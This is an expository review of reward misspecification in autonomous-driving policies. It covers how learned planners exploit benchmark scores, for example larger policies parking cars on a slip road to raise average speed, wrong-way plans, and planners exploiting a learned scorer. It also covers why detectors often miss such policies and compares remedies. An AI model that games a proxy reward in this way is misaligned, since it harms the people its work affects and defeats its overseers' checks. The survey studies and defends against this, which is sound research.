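Benchmark designers sometimes deliberately excuse a planner for breaking a rule that the human driver also broke. Cao and colleagues' version of EPDMS, for example, removes the penalty if the human broke the same rule in the same scene. This prevents unfair penalties when a label is wrong, or when the driver briefly used the opposite lane to get around an obstacle. But it also means that a planner can go unpenalized for a bad habit in the scenes where the human had it. As the researchers describe it, the exception depends only on whether the human broke the rule, so a planner that stayed in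 the opposite lane much longer than the human did might also escape the penalty.

When a policy breaks driving conventions at the same rate as people do, this is often not a failure, because a car that never broke one would get stuck behind an unloading lorry. But an average rate can hide a difference in where the breaches happen. A policy might match the human average by queueing properly at most exits and jumping the queue every time at one of them.

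### Sudden changes in more capable policies

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, found early evidence that studying weaker versions of a policy and extending the trend can fail to predict bad driving. They trained policies of different sizes on flawed rewards and measured how well each did on the intended reward.

In the paper's main driving example, cars from a slip road join a motorway. Most of the traffic follows the Intelligent Driver Model, but a learned policy controls the acceleration of a few automated cars. For each automated car, the policy receives the position and speed of that car and its immediate neighbours in front and behind. The true objective is to keep commutes short and avoid strong acceleration. The proxy replaces commute time with the average speed of all the cars.

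Small networks learned to merge, which slowed the motorway traffic slightly. Larger networks stopped the automated cars on the slip road so that they never merged, the same exploit that Laidlaw and colleagues later reported. The average speed rose, but the average commute became much longer. The change came abruptly at a certain network size, and a developer could not have predicted it from the smaller networks' results.

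Pan and colleagues tested nine flawed rewards in four simulated tasks: traffic, epidemic policy, insulin dosing and a video game. More capable policies did worse on the true reward in five of the nine cases. The drop was abrupt in four of those, three of them in traffic. One of these traffic rewards counted speed only near the merge, and another penalised lane changes too lightly.

In another traffic experiment, they varied capability through precision of control instead of size, by rounding each acceleration command to the nearest multiple of a fixed step. As the steps got finer and control more precise, the proxy reward stayed roughly constant while the true reward fell.

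The well-known motorway example is unusual. In most of the nine cases, the proxy and the true reward rose and fell together across a policy's drives. Pan and colleagues found a negative correlation only for the merging task with average speed as the proxy. A designer who had measured both rewards on a few dozen drives could have rejected that proxy in advance. Some of the other cases are more worrying because they went wrong despite a strong positive correlation.

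The policies were also tiny by current standards, and the experiment compared separately trained networks of different sizes, so it does not show that one car's driving can change suddenly. Laidlaw and colleagues' result is evidence that the exploit occurs, but not that such a change does. There is also contrary evidence from Gigaflow, a much larger policy than Tartu's and trained on far more driving, which rarely ran red lights under a similar reward. Greater capability can make an exploit possible, but it can also increase the reward a policy gets from driving properly.

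Pan and colleagues then tried to detect the bad policies without using the true reward. They gave each detector a trusted policy that people had checked and found acceptable. The detector ran the unknown policy, compared its actions with what the trusted policy would have done in the same situations, and treated large differences as suspicious. The table shows the chance that a detector rated a randomly chosen bad policy as more suspicious than a randomly chosen acceptable one. Guessing would give 50%. Two detectors averaged the differences over a drive, each with a different measure of distance, and the third used the gap between the largest and smallest difference.

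| Task | Policies (bad ones) | Average, Jensen–Shannon | Average, Hellinger | Range, Hellinger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merging, wrong weights | 10 (7) | 81% | 81% | 76% |
| Merging, speed counted only near the merge | 16 (9) | 75% | 75% | 57% |
| Merging, speed instead of commute time | 23 (7) | 53% | 55% | 71% |
| Bottleneck, wrong weights | 12 (9) | 89% | 89% | 74% |
| Epidemic policy, political cost ignored | 13 (6) | 45% | 60% | 88% |

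Each detector scored below 60% on at least one task. On the example with the blocked slip road, the two averaging detectors were barely better than guessing. Detection is probably hard partly because a policy that drives better than the trusted one also acts differently from it. The samples are small, however. The 71% in that row means the detector ordered 80 of 112 pairs correctly, and a single researcher labelled all the policies. Pan and colleagues presented these detectors as a starting point for others to improve on.

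The experiment is stronger evidence that such failures are hard to predict than that they are hard to notice. Anyone watching the simulation would see cars parked on a slip road. The detectors struggled because they were not given a measure of commute time, which a traffic authority could easily collect. Commercial developers can usually watch their cars too, so an abrupt change is most dangerous when it is rare or looks like ordinary driving.

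### When thousands of cars share one policy

A failure can go unnoticed in testing because it is subtle or because it is rare. Some of the failures found so far are subtle and probably do little harm, such as the extra jerk in Plan-R1's driving, which few passengers would complain about. A cautious rollout may reveal such failures before they spread. But a rare failure can be severe. Cars that drove past stopped school buses put children at risk, even if they seldom encountered one.

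A staged rollout finds some breaches quickly. If a breach occurs once every 10,000 km on average, a hundred cars that each drive 300 km a day will cover 30,000 km and have a 95% chance of encountering it on the first day. Starting small also limits the damage while engineers find and fix the cause. If a fix takes 30 days, a hundred cars would commit about 90 breaches, compared with about 2,700 for a fleet of 3,000.

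A hundred cars would need about 1,000 days to have the same chance of seeing a rarer event, one that happens once per 10 million km. Few companies would wait that long before expanding. A fleet of 3,000 would need only 33 days, so the company would probably learn of the problem after it had put thousands of cars on the road.

These figures also hold only if somebody records the breach. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, advises readers of a drug trial that found no side effects to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for them. When a car jumps a queue, nobody files a crash report and the safety driver usually doesn't take over. If one victim in a thousand complains, a breach that happens every 10,000 km leads to one complaint every 10 million km, and the company still has to recognise that complaint as part of a pattern.

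When every car in a fleet runs the same policy, a fault at a particular kind of junction affects all of them there, day after day. Human drivers differ, so a bad habit in one is no reason to expect it in the rest. If three thousand of them did share the habit, they would commit as many breaches over the same distance, so a large fleet does not make each kilometre of driving worse. A software update can introduce a fault across the fleet within weeks, but an update can also remove it just as fast, and human drivers' bad habits cannot be corrected that way.

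Queue-jumping does limited direct harm, because the people in the queue lose only about as much time as the car gains. If 3,000 cars each save 90 seconds a day by cutting in, they shift 75 hours of waiting a day onto other people, which is unfair but doesn't increase the total. The greater risk may be that human drivers respond by closing the gaps in front of them or by jumping the queue themselves, which is plausible but so far supported only by argument.

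RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* argues that holding cars back until developers have found every subtle fault may also lead to deaths. At the death rate that Kalra and Paddock used, a fleet 20% safer than human drivers would prevent about two deaths per billion miles, and most people would accept a lot of queue-jumping in exchange for that. Kalra and Paddock recommend pilot projects, and regulations that change as evidence comes in. They also expect uncertainty to remain, because confirming that a fleet is 20% safer would take 11 billion miles of driving.

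## Trials of methods meant to prevent metric exploitation

Since testing will miss some faults, developers also try to keep training from producing them. They can add missing terms to the score, keep the policy close to human driving, rank the rules so that no amount of progress outweighs a crash, or train a model to judge the driving. Most trials of these methods report benchmark scores, which are weak evidence when the scores themselves are in doubt, and few checked whether a known exploit went away.

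### Adding the missing terms

NAVSIM's developers filled several gaps in PDMS with the extended score:

EPDMS = NC × DAC × DDC × TLC × (5·EP + 5·TTC + 2·LK + 2·HC + 2·EC) / 16

NC, DAC, EP and TTC measure collisions, road departures, progress and time to collision, as in PDMS. The other terms are new or changed.

| Term | What it measures |
|---|---|
| DDC (driving direction) | 1, 0.5 or 0, depending on how far the car travels against traffic in any one second, ignoring junctions |
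| TLC (traffic lights) | 0 if the car runs a red light, otherwise 1 |
| LK (lane keeping) | 0 if the car stays more than half a metre from the route's centre line for two seconds, ignoring junctions |
| HC (history comfort) | The old comfort limits, applied to the recorded past and the simulated future joined together |
| EC (extended comfort) | 1 if two successive plans imply nearly the same acceleration, jerk and turning at the times they share |

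Before the formula combines the subscores, the human filter, the exception described earlier, excuses breaches that the recorded driver also committed. It gives the planner full marks on any term where the human scored 0, but does not apply to terms where the human scored higher. It can therefore excuse a serious breach while a milder one is still penalised. A human who covers 7 metres against traffic in one second scores 0 for direction, so a planner that copies the manoeuvre loses no marks. If the human covers only 4 metres, the direction score is 0.5, the filter does not apply, and a planner that does the same has its whole score halved.

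Changes to the filter can shift scores by more than the gap between leading planners. Ang and colleagues report that a correction to the filter's code raised the score of their planner, CLOVER, from 87.2 to 90.4 out of 100, and that of a rival, SparseDriveV2, from 86.7 to 90.1.

Making driving direction a multiplier closes the loophole exposed by Zhu and colleagues' wrong-way plans and lowers those plans' scores by 0.797 on average. A weighted term would have been weaker. If direction had a weight of 5 alongside PDMS's existing terms, driving the wrong way could lower the score by at most 5/17, or 0.29. A planner that scored 0.5 for direction could make up the whole loss by raising its progress score from 0.5 to 1.

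The new term still misses some wrong-way driving. It counts the metres a car travels in the oncoming lane in one second, so a car that stays below about 2 m/s (7 km/h) there keeps a full score indefinitely. The exemption for junctions also covers cars that have no reason to be in the oncoming lane.

EPDMS exposes some score gains that don't reflect better driving. It reduced DiffusionDrive's advantage after optimisation from 0.029 to 0.003. Part of this reduction came from history comfort, which fell from 0.984 to 0.891, probably because more of the optimised plans began with a jolt. But EPDMS is hardly better than PDMS at separating similar plans. DiffusionDrive's candidate paths still tied for the highest score in 269 of 450 scenes, compared with 274 under PDMS.

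Scoring comfort on a continuous scale doesn't solve this problem either. Zhu and colleagues tested three graded replacements for the pass-or-fail comfort term in PDMS. Even with the strictest, the optimised version of DiffusionDrive kept 65% of its advantage on one test set and 75% on another. A graded term can distinguish a gentle stop from a hard one, but it still measures the car's motion after the controller has smoothed it.

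NAVSIM's official two-stage test is more demanding. The planner is tested first on 450 original scenes, then on 5,462 synthetic scenes in which the car starts from a different position, and the final score is the product of the two stages' results. Zhu and colleagues tested four planners this way before and after reinforcement learning.

| Planner | Gain in PDMS on the original scenes | Change in two-stage EPDMS | Extended comfort, original scenes |
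|---|---|---|---|
| ReCogDrive-2B | +0.105 | −0.008 | 0.76 → 0.33 |
| ReCogDrive-8B | +0.079 | −0.008 | 0.77 → 0.20 |
| Qwen-Drive | +0.063 | +0.003 | 0.81 → 0.34 |
| NoRD | +0.152 | +0.079 | 0.60 → 0.65 |

For the first three planners, the two-stage change is too small to distinguish from zero. They left the road less often and made more progress, but their successive plans agreed much less. Extended comfort, which measures this agreement, has 2 of the 16 points of weight, so falls of this size can lower the score by 0.05 to 0.07, which may be most of the loss. The test also used rendered images instead of recorded ones, which could explain some of the loss.

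Extended comfort therefore detected a fault that PDMS missed. The effect of optimising planners for it is less clear. CLOVER initially scored only 35.0 out of 100 on this term, because it chose among many nearly tied paths and could jump from one to another. Ang and colleagues added a penalty for straying from the path of a second planner, trained only by imitation. This raised extended comfort to 75.5 and EPDMS from 89.3 to 90.4. A planner could also score well by being slow to change its path, which would be dangerous if a child stepped into the road between one plan and the next.

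All of these repairs depend on somebody noticing what the reward leaves out. Neither Gigaflow's adjustable weights nor the simple route-completion reward of Jaeger and colleagues can correct for something missing from the reward.

### Staying close to human driving

Human drivers already follow many conventions that nobody has written into a score. A policy that stays close to their driving may therefore follow those conventions too. The system that Lu and colleagues at Waymo described in *Imitation Is Not Enough* combined imitation with the penalties for collisions and leaving the road mentioned earlier. Leaving out a term that encourages exploration, their policy maximised

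average reward + λ × average log π(human action | situation).

The second part increases with the probability the policy gives to the recorded driver's actions, and λ sets the weight of this part. They trained on more than 100,000 miles of urban driving and reported over 38% fewer failures than imitation alone in the most difficult scenarios. This is evidence that adding rewards can reduce the failures of imitation, but it doesn't show how well imitation prevents a policy from exploiting its rewards.

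Human-regularised self-play, which Cornelisse and Vinitsky introduced in 2024, starts from the other direction. The cars learn by self-play, as in Gigaflow, but pay a penalty for departing from a reference policy that imitates people. The penalty is usually the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

KL = Σ π(a) × log(π(a) / π_ref(a)),

where the sum runs over the possible actions, π is the trained policy and π_ref is the reference. It is zero when the two policies choose every action equally often.

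Suppose human drivers jump the queue at 2% of exits. A policy that always jumps it has a KL divergence from human driving of log(1/0.02), or 3.9. If jumping the queue gains G points and β is the weight of the KL penalty, the best policy for this single choice multiplies the human odds of jumping by e^(G/β). When G equals β, the car jumps the queue at about 5% of exits. When G is five times β, it does so at 75%. The penalty makes the exploit less frequent but leaves the incentive in place, so the car still jumps the queue at most exits if the gain is large enough.

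*SPACER* (Chang, Rangesh and colleagues, 2025) strengthened the anchor by using a much better reference, a model called CAT-K that was trained on human driving and had information about every vehicle in the scene. The paper compared the methods on Waymo's test of how closely simulated traffic resembles recorded traffic. The distance in the table is how far a simulated car was, on average, from the recorded path in its closest attempt.

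| Method | Realism score | Distance (m) |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play alone | 0.710 | 12.7 |
| Human-regularised self-play | 0.716 | 12.3 |
| SPACeR | 0.741 | 4.1 |
| SMART (imitation) | 0.720 | 1.8 |
| CAT-K (imitation) | 0.766 | 1.5 |

The earlier method barely improved on plain self-play, although a rival team implemented the version tested. SPACeR came much closer to human driving, and Chang and colleagues report that it left the road and collided less often than the imitation models. It did not need an excellent reference, since the trained policy reached 0.73 even with a small one that scored only 0.64.

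The anchor also let the researchers remove the reward for reaching a goal, a proxy that encourages cars to accelerate unnaturally. With the anchor in place, training without that reward slightly improved realism. This is an advantage over adding reward terms, because a policy cannot exploit a term that designers have removed.

#### When likeness becomes the target

Likeness to human driving is itself a proxy, and the results depend on how it is measured. Chang and colleagues also tried a reward equal to the log-probability that the reference model gave to each action. Training with this reward and the goal reward raised the measured likelihood but made the driving less varied. The average distance from the recorded paths was 21.1 metres, compared with 14.4 metres for training on the task reward alone and 4.1 metres when the KL penalty replaced the log-probability reward.

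The exit queue helps to explain the difference. A car that always stays in line gets an average log-probability of −0.02, while one that jumps the queue 2% of the time, as people do, gets −0.10. The likelihood reward is therefore highest for a policy that always does the most common thing, even where human drivers vary, whereas the KL penalty is lowest for a policy that matches the human mixture, including the 2% who jump the queue. Neither measure separates the human habits worth copying from the rest.

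Scoring simulated cars on how closely they match recorded driving can also penalise good driving. In one of Chang and colleagues' examples, the recorded driver turned into a car park, while the simulated car went straight on and stayed on the road. Waymo's test gave the simulated car a low score on map-following. The test can even favour cars that repeat apparent collisions caused by sensor errors in the recordings.

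*Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks* (Hajieghrary, Walter and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of three planners on 150 Waymo scenes against 25 rules. The planners' average compliance ranged only from 91.5% to 93.6% on the 16 safety and traffic rules, but from 33.0% to 89.9% on two rules that measure distance from the recorded human path. With those two rules included, the researchers' own planner did worse than the human replay in 44 scenes and better in 32. On the safety and traffic rules alone, it did worse in 30 and better in 34.

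They argue for separating likeness from quality with the example of an empty road that has two lanes in the same direction. One car follows the recorded path, and another makes exactly the same movements in the next lane. Rules about safety, comfort and law score the two cars equally, but a likeness rule marks the second car down. Any score that includes a likeness rule therefore measures something besides driving quality.

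#### The correlated-proxies method

Comparing actions moment by moment can miss an exploit that builds up slowly. A human driver at the end of a slip road sometimes waits for a second. A car that keeps waiting may differ only a little from that driver at each moment, yet it ends up parked there for minutes. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore penalise differences in how often the policies reach each combination of situation and action. If μ is that frequency for the new policy and μ₀ for the human-like one, their measure is

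χ² = Σ (μ − μ₀)² / μ₀.

If human-like cars spend 0.1% of their time stationary at the end of the slip road and a new policy spends 50% of its time there, that situation alone adds (0.5 − 0.001)² / 0.001, or about 249, to the chi-squared divergence between the two. With a correlation of 0.8 between the proxy and the true reward, the proxy score would then have to rise by more than nine standard deviations before the guarantee described earlier ensured any true improvement.

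The penalty follows from the guarantee. Training maximises the proxy minus a multiple of √χ², and a separate network estimates the divergence by learning to distinguish the two policies' behaviour. In the traffic simulator where cars had learned to block the on-ramp, training with the penalty produced a better total commute time than the human-like policy it started from. This is the most direct evidence for anchoring, because the researchers tested the penalty against a known exploit and measured the true objective.

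This evidence covers only one exploit, in a simulator with a few automated cars. The penalty has to be the right size, and it penalises a useful manoeuvre that humans rarely make as heavily as a harmful one. Results from other planners are mixed. NoRD's fixed set of human-derived paths may have protected it, but Qwen-Drive's reward for staying near the human path did not prevent its losses in closed loop.

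### Ranking rules by priority

In a weighted score, enough progress can offset almost any rule violation. Rulebooks, an approach that Censi and colleagues published in 2019, prevent this by ranking the rules in order of priority. Each rule measures how badly a drive violates it. The drive that does better on the highest rule is rated better overall, and lower rules matter only when drives tie on the higher ones.

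Suppose the rulebook's first rule is to avoid driving against traffic and its second is to avoid delay. One car waits 90 seconds behind an obstruction. Another drives five metres in the oncoming lane and loses no time. If a weighted score deducts 10 points per metre and 1 point per second, the second car scores higher, at −50 against −90. Under the rulebook, the first car ranks higher however long it waits, because the first rule takes priority.

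That answer is right for an impatient driver but not for one stuck behind a lorry that will be unloading for an hour. A strict order also makes very small differences decisive. If the top rule counted any increase in crash risk, the car would never set off, because every trip adds some risk. Designers can have the rule ignore risks below a threshold, but then the rule does nothing to reduce risks already below it.

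Hajieghrary and colleagues, who work mainly at the lorry-automation company Torc Robotics, built a controller, rather than a learned policy, that approximates such an order. Ten times a second, it searches for the best path over the next three seconds, using nine families of rules in four tiers: safety, regulation, comfort and efficiency. Enforcing the order strictly would take several searches in sequence, which they considered too slow, so they used a single search that squares each violation and multiplies it by 100 million, 100,000, 100 or 1, depending on the tier.

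These weights favour the higher tiers but don't guarantee them priority. The penalty for breaking the road-edge rule by s metres is 100,000,000 × s², and the penalty for exceeding the speed limit by 1 m/s is 100,000. The two are equal when s is 0.032, so the controller would break the road-edge rule by up to about 3 centimetres to avoid speeding by 1 m/s. Squaring makes the penalties for small violations especially low, even in the top tier.

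With tiered weights, the controller averaged 0.04 percentage points below the human replay on the safety and traffic rules. With all four weights equal, it was 0.91 points below. Hajieghrary and colleagues then tested whether the ordering had helped or just the heavier top weights. Raising all four weights to 100 million left the controller 1.03 points below the human replay. In a smaller set of 40 scenes, widening the gaps between the tiers while keeping their geometric mean fixed reduced the shortfall from 1.08 to 0.68 points. Ordering seems to help, but the whole effect is about one point, and the 95% interval for the tiered controller's result runs from −1.07 to +0.52.

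The results for individual rules fit the intended priority order less well. Compliance with the rules against driving on non-traversable and non-drivable surfaces fell by 2.9 and 2.1 points, although the controller puts the road edge in its top tier. Compliance with the following-distance rule, in the bottom tier, rose by 2.6 points. The controller also relaxed its road-edge rule in 4.9% of time steps and its speed rule in only 1.6%, although speed ranks lower. These results don't prove that it traded safety for efficiency, because its internal rules are simplified versions of those used in the test. The declines were concentrated in scenes where the controller strayed furthest from the human path.

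Ranking also does not help with rules that the controller leaves out. Twelve of the 25 test rules, including those for stop signs, crosswalks and giving way, have no term of their own in the controller. It often complied with them anyway, partly because some rarely applied. The controller records how far it relaxes each rule it does have, so after an incident an engineer could see whether it gave up speed, comfort or distance from the road edge. NHTSA's investigators cannot easily learn this about a neural network.

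### Learning the reward from judgements

People can often recognise bad driving that they would struggle to define in a formula. A learned reward tries to capture this ability with a model trained on judgements of good and bad driving, whose ratings serve as the reward. In *DriveReward*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained such a model with one billion parameters. Given a front-camera image, the car's speed and acceleration, the navigation command and a proposed path, it writes out its reasoning and scores.

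Software, not people, produced the training judgements. A simulator calculated the PDMS terms, and a formula checked whether the path ended close enough to the human's to count as following the navigation command. A larger AI model, Qwen3.5, judged legality from the image with the path drawn on it, giving 0 for running a red light, 0.5 for crossing a solid line and 1 otherwise. DriveReward therefore inherits the gaps in PDMS and any mistakes Qwen makes.

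On 5,000 test samples, the model agreed with these labels 80.6% of the time on collisions, 81.2% on staying within the drivable area and 97.6% on legality. The legality figure may overstate how well the model detects violations. If 97% of the sample paths were legal, a model that labeled every path legal would catch no violations and still agree 97% of the time.

Chen and colleagues then used the model as a reward for training a policy on Bench2Drive, a closed-loop benchmark that the model had not been trained on.

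| Training | Driving score | Success rate (%) | Comfort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 40.2 | 14.5 | 42.9 |
| Learned PDMS | 51.4 | 20.8 | 19.2 |
| Calculated PDMS | 55.0 | 25.0 | 14.8 |
| Calculated PDMS plus learned command and legality scores | 57.1 | 27.2 | 11.4 |

The learned reward improved the policy, but less than the formula it imitates. It helped most as a supplement, by adding judgements that PDMS lacks. Comfort fell each time the driving score rose, ending at about a quarter of its starting value. The table does not show whether the cars drove more roughly to score higher or spent less time standing still. The second explanation is possible because *Comfortably Stuck* found that Bench2Drive's comfort metric mostly tracks standing still.

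A smaller trial tested more directly how a planner performs when it relies on the model's ratings. The planner AdaThinkDrive proposed four paths per scene, and DriveReward chose one. Average PDMS rose from 90.3 to 90.5, while always choosing the best path would have given 93.0. The chosen paths made more progress (87.1 against 84.4) but did worse on collisions, road departures and time to collision. DriveReward often misjudges safety, so one would expect the paths it rates highest to include some that are more dangerous than their ratings suggest.

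#### Whether policies exploit a learned judge

Stronger optimisation against a learned scorer can do much more damage. The search by Xu and colleagues, described earlier, created paths that a learned scorer overrated, which sharply lowered a planner's true benchmark score. The experiment tested exploitation directly because the researchers could compare the scorer's ratings with the score it was meant to predict.

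CLOVER gives a less certain example. When Ang and colleagues trained the planner and its scorer together without alternating between them, PDMS collapsed to below 10. They attribute this to drift, in which the planner's paths move away from those the scorer has learned to score. A planner exploiting the scorer's errors could produce the same collapse, and the final score alone is not enough to tell which happened.

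Their full method avoids the collapse by taking turns. It first retrains the scorer on the planner's current paths, using true PDMS values, and then moves the planner a little towards the paths that the scorer prefers. Let p be the share of the planner's current paths that are truly good, and let the share among the preferred paths be higher by ξ. If the planner moves a fraction α of the way towards the preferred paths, with an error of at most η, the new share of good paths is at least

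p + αξ − η.

Of CLOVER's paths, 35.4% had a perfect PDMS, but among those the scorer rated 0.95 or higher, 69.7% did. Moving a tenth of the way towards this higher-rated group should therefore raise the share of perfect scores by about 3.4 percentage points, minus the error. The full method scored 94.5 PDMS, compared with 94.1 without this refinement.

The scorer can be wrong about some paths, but it must continue to rank better ones higher as the planner changes. With CLOVER, the researchers can check this at any time because a program calculates PDMS. Checking a judge trained on human opinion would require people to keep reviewing the new policy's driving, including behaviour they had never seen before. The guarantee also assumes that PDMS is correct, so it doesn't protect against wrong-way driving that PDMS ignores.

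### What each remedy needs in advance

The red-light trick from Tartu and the queue-jumping car are useful test cases because their scoring failed in different ways. The Tartu reward penalised driving against the lane direction too lightly. The queue-jumping car's score at the exit did not count other drivers' waiting time. The last two columns of the table are predictions based on how the remedies work, not experimental results.

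| Remedy | What designers need beforehand | Red-light trick | Queue-jumping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding a term | The missing attribute and a way to measure it | Easy to fix once somebody has seen it | Hard, because a proper merge at roadworks can look the same |
| Staying close to human driving | Good demonstrations | Likely to help, since few drivers do this | Could hold it near the human rate |
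| Ranking rules | An agreed order that covers every concern | Likely to help if lane direction outranks progress | No help without a rule about queues |
| Learned judge | Reliable judges who see enough of the scene | Likely to help if the judge notices the light | Depends on seeing the whole approach |

Keeping a policy close to human driving is the only one of these methods that can limit an exploit nobody has thought of, because it discourages any unfamiliar behaviour. For the same reason, it offers little protection against faults that human drivers share, and it discourages improvements on human driving. Adding terms and ranking rules can require better driving than people manage, but only in ways that designers have specified.

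A model trained to judge driving could in principle detect faults that nobody has named, if it learned from people who recognised them. DriveReward would probably fail to detect queue-jumping, because its front camera might show a gap and a smooth path into it but not the driver behind who has to brake. Fixing this would require a wider view and a longer recording, not just a better model.

Agreeing on how to rank driving goals may be harder than collecting data. Passengers would probably rank a short journey above sparing strangers in a queue a longer wait, and the people in the queue would not. A weighted score makes this choice implicitly through its weights, while a rulebook requires somebody to write it down. Training on human recordings copies whatever drivers in one city happened to do, and a learned judge depends on whose judgments it was trained on.
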